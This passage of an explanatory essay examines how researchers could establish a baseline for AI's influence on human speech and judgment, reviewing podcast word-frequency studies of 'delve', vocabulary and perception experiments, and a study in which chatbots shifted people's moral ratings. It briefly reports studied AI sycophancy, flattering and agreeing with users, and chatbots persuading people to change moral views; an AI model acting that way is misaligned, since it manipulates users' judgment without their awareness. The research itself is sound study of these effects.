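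Suppose ChatGPT made all the donor words 10 percent more common. "Delve" is 44 percent above its control, so it would be 1.44 × 1.10 = 1.58 times as common as it would have been without ChatGPT, a rise of 58 percent. The same podcast data would also fit a case in which ChatGPT made the donor words 10 percent less common, and the true rise would then be about 30 percent.

The researchers reply that a gap between favored and neutral words would still show that ChatGPT's preferences had spread into speech. That is a good defense of their main claim, that influence exists. It doesn't help someone who needs the baseline, because both kinds of words would then be influenced, like users and non-users in the same town.

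The control also becomes less reliable with time. The only connection between "delve" and the control words "dose" and "Mars" is that their frequencies moved together for six years. By April 2026 the researchers were assuming that this match had held for more than three years after ChatGPT's release, but a Mars landing or a new drug could have changed how often people said "Mars" or "dose" without affecting "delve".

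### A lottery between "mug" and "cup"

Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether talking with a chatbot is enough to change someone's vocabulary. Each participant played 12 rounds of a guessing game in which a chatbot described a picture and the participant had to find it among six. Each participant's game involved nine of 18 pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "repair" and "fix". The chatbot used one word from each pair, chosen at random.

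After three minutes of arithmetic and visual puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud for a future human player, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent of the time. When they later had to choose between the two words for a picture, 63 percent of their choices matched the chatbot's. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

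The lottery makes this strong evidence that the chatbot's word choice affected people's own, because it rules out that the chatbot had merely picked words they already preferred. But every participant played with the chatbot, so the experiment has no group that shows what people would have said without it.

To see what this leaves unknown, suppose the figures were for "mug" alone, so that 58 percent of people say "mug" after a chatbot has said "mug" and 23 percent do after it has said "cup". Suppose also that hearing a word never makes anyone less likely to use it. The share who would say "mug" without any chatbot could then be anywhere from 23 to 58 percent:

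- If it is 55 percent, a chatbot that says "mug" adds 3 points and one that says "cup" takes away 32.
- If it is 25 percent, a chatbot that says "mug" adds 33 points and one that says "cup" takes away 2.

The 35-point difference measures how strongly the chatbot pushes people from one word toward the other, but it would be the same wherever the baseline lay between 58 and 23. Recruiting a million participants would make both figures more precise without showing how people would speak if nothing pushed them.

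A group that described the pictures without first playing the game would narrow this down, but it still wouldn't be free of AI influence. About 96 percent of the participants had used a chatbot before, and most of those used one more than once a week, so the group's descriptions would show how people speak after a short break from AI.

People also pick up words from each other, and Yakura and colleagues note that the effect they found is about as large as in studies of human conversation. But a chatbot talks with far more people than any one person does, so it can push millions of them the same way, whereas two friends may influence each other in opposite directions. In the researchers' simulation of 2,000 speakers, a single source that never changed its word and had contact with at most a tenth of the speakers also shifted the speech of people who had no contact with it.

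### Was the change already under way?

Language models learn from human writing, and human raters then reward the answers they like. If both the writing and the raters favor words that are already coming into fashion, a model could overuse words that were about to spread anyway.

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared conversations from before and after 2022 in 17 science and technology podcasts. Their sample had 22 million words, with the same number of episodes of each podcast from each period. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six less common. Overall, use of these words rose by about 23 percent, while use of a comparison set of synonyms rose by about 3 percent, within the range of chance. "Delve" rose by 47 percent, but its count went only from about 30 to about 50, too few for a statistically significant result.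 "Realm" and "crucial", also typical of AI writing, became significantly less common.

Anderson and colleagues point out that many AI-associated words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. These words may have begun to spread rapidly on their own, as "touch base" and "awesome" did in the 2000s, with language models only amplifying the trend. "Either way, there is no counterfactual", they write. To attribute the change to AI, they would want a study that follows speakers for years and records how much AI-generated language each one encounters.

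Yakura and colleagues' estimate of the counterfactual depends on the assumption that the donors show what would have happened without ChatGPT. Their method accounts for a steady rise before 2022, because the control is made up of donors with the same rise, but not for a rise that would have sped up after 2022 even without ChatGPT. Suppose a word appeared in 10 of every 1,000 episodes in 2022 and would have reached 13 without ChatGPT, but reached 16 with it. If the donors stayed flat, the control would still be at 10, and the researchers would attribute a rise of 6 to ChatGPT, twice its real effect of 3. The test with earlier dates makes it less likely that this happened to dozens of words at the same moment, but can't rule it out for any particular word.

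A language that ChatGPT had barely influenced could serve as a control for English, but *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) suggests that such a language would be hard to find. For each language, Juzek gave a GPT model the first halves of news sentences and compared its endings with the real ones to find the 20 words it overused most. These words were on average 15.1 percent more common in news from 2023 and 2024 than in news from 2020 and 2021, and they rose in 26 of the 34 languages. Comparison words, which the model used about as often as people do, became 4.5 percent less common. Verbs meaning "emphasize" were among the overused words in 24 languages.

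The words rose by 71 percent in German and 50 percent in Czech, so neither language could serve as a clean baseline for English. They fell by 22 to 33 percent in Korean, Japanese and Persian, but Juzek warns that the mix of news sites in the data changes from year to year. The study is correlational, and because it uses written texts, some of the increase may come directly from AI tools. In the ten languages with data going back to 2012, the words Juzek tracked were often rising slightly before ChatGPT and rose faster afterward, which is consistent with AI amplifying existing trends.

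To separate the two explanations, a company could pair words with similar histories before releasing a model and randomly choose which word in each pair the model would favor. The favored words would then be no more likely than the others to be in fashion, so any systematic difference between the two groups would come from the model. The interval for "delve" in science podcasts extends about 20 points either way. Averaging the effect over 100 equally variable words whose other changes were unrelated would reduce that to about 2 points.

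This lottery would still measure only the gap between how often people say favored and unfavored words. If the two are synonyms, each extra "mug" may replace a "cup", and the gap counts the same influence twice. If they are unrelated, the unfavored words are a better baseline, but only if the model doesn't change how often people say them.

### Avoiding words that sound like AI

By 2024, newspapers and social media were discussing "delve" as a sign of AI writing. A podcast host who stops saying it to avoid sounding like a chatbot is also influenced by AI, even if she has never used one. The baseline therefore has to exclude both avoidance and imitation of AI wording.

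Imitation and avoidance can cancel out. Suppose 10 in 1,000 episodes would contain "delve" without ChatGPT. If imitation adds three episodes and avoidance removes three, the count is still 10. Something like this must have happened as "delve" fell from above its control to below it, because the gap was zero at some point in between. A researcher who looked only at that month would have found no sign of influence. The frequency would have matched the baseline by coincidence, which nobody could have known without the baseline.

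However, avoidance may not explain the fall. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, notes that the models changed at about the same time as the public's opinion of "delve", so the podcast data can't separate the two causes. In tests by Yakura and colleagues, editing by GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds of finding "delve" in an abstract by about 380. Editing by GPT-4o multiplied them by 40, and GPT-5 used the word less than people do.

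*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, favors the second explanation. Eleven of 17 words typical of AI had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, and seven of those were below their earlier level by 2026. Other changes in style did not reverse, and authors cut back on only some of the 17 words. The study therefore concludes that authors were still using AI but that newer models no longer produced the same words. This explanation is plausible for papers that AI helped to write, but the study is weaker evidence about speech.

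Neither explanation fully fits the podcast results. If newer models had merely stopped producing "delve", its frequency should have returned to the control's level, but it fell below that level. In sports podcasts, where use of the word had never clearly risen, the latest estimate is 38 percent below the control. People may be avoiding the word, or they may be learning from models that now underuse it. After three years, the control may also overestimate the word's expected frequency.

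Han suggests comparing words that models favor equally but that differ in how widely people recognize them as signs of AI. If speakers avoid words they associate with AI, use of the widely recognized words should fall while use of the others stays high. Researchers could also watch for changes in speech soon after a new model starts using a word more or less often. Both tests would help explain the fall, but the baseline would still depend on the donors.

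### What people apply a word to

Even a perfect baseline for "delve" would show only how often people say it, but a company that defines manipulation by human usage needs to know which acts people call manipulation.

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) studied the contexts of words as well as their frequency. They used more than 37,000 papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT's release to measure how similar each word's contexts are to those of its 100 nearest neighbors. A word has probably become more specialized if this similarity rises and more general if it falls. Words that became more frequent tended to become more general, but the correlation was weak (−0.26). Contexts are a closer measure of usage than counts, but they don't show whether a reader would call a particular act manipulation. The podcast method can't be extended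 to such judgments either, because nobody can now find out how the speakers would have judged flattery in 2019.

Experiments can measure AI influence directly by comparing people's answers before and during contact with an AI. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, briefly showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy. They made exactly half of the sets sadder. Before any contact with the AI, participants called 49.9 percent of the sets "more sad". They then worked alongside an AI with a strong bias toward "more sad", giving their own answer to each set before seeing the AI's. The share they called "more sad" averaged 56.3 percent with the AI and reached 61.4 percent in the last block. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such rise.

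This study measured the same people before they encountered the AI in question, and it could compare their responses with a correct answer of 50 percent. A study of "manipulation" would lack both the earlier measurement and the correct answer. To build a set of sales conversations of which exactly half are manipulative, researchers would first have to decide what manipulation is.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could change what people consider immoral. Fifty-three people rated, on a nine-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with one that kept to neutral topics. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell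 from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings after the neutral conversations barely changed.

The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness when it was below. Extreme first ratings tend to move toward the middle when people rate something again, so some of the change might have happened without the argument. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule this out, but assigning the direction at random would have been more convincing. The neutral condition also involved a chatbot, so this experiment, too, had no group without AI.

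*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) includes a holdout group. In its experiment, 410 people labeled quotes from community conversations with themes such as "vaccine hesitancy". Some saw labels suggested by a language model and others saw no suggestions. The suggestions significantly changed which labels people applied, although participants were free to ignore them. The group without suggestions provides a baseline for this task, but its members had been exposed to AI outside the experiment, like everybody else. The suggestions were also on the screen while people worked, so the experiment doesn't show whether their understanding of the themes changed.

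The researchers then used the labels to grade the language models, which scored significantly better against labels that people had produced with AI suggestions. A chatbot company could make the same mistake if it let the people it hired to judge whether its chatbot is manipulative use AI to help.

Warning the judges probably wouldn't solve this. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts in their lives with an AI system. Warnings that the AI might be sycophantic (prone to flattering users and agreeing with them) changed what people thought of it but not how much it influenced their judgment.

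A company could instead randomize which acts its chatbot discusses. Before release, it would list 200 borderline cases of manipulation, such as flattering a customer or exaggerating an apology, and randomly draw 100 that the chatbot must never describe or judge. Nobody would have to give up the chatbot. A later survey about those 100 acts would show people's uninfluenced usage if they judged each act separately, but people extend what they learn about one act to others. Someone who has come to see flattery as tact will probably be more forgiving of an exaggerated apology too, even if no chatbot has mentioned one.
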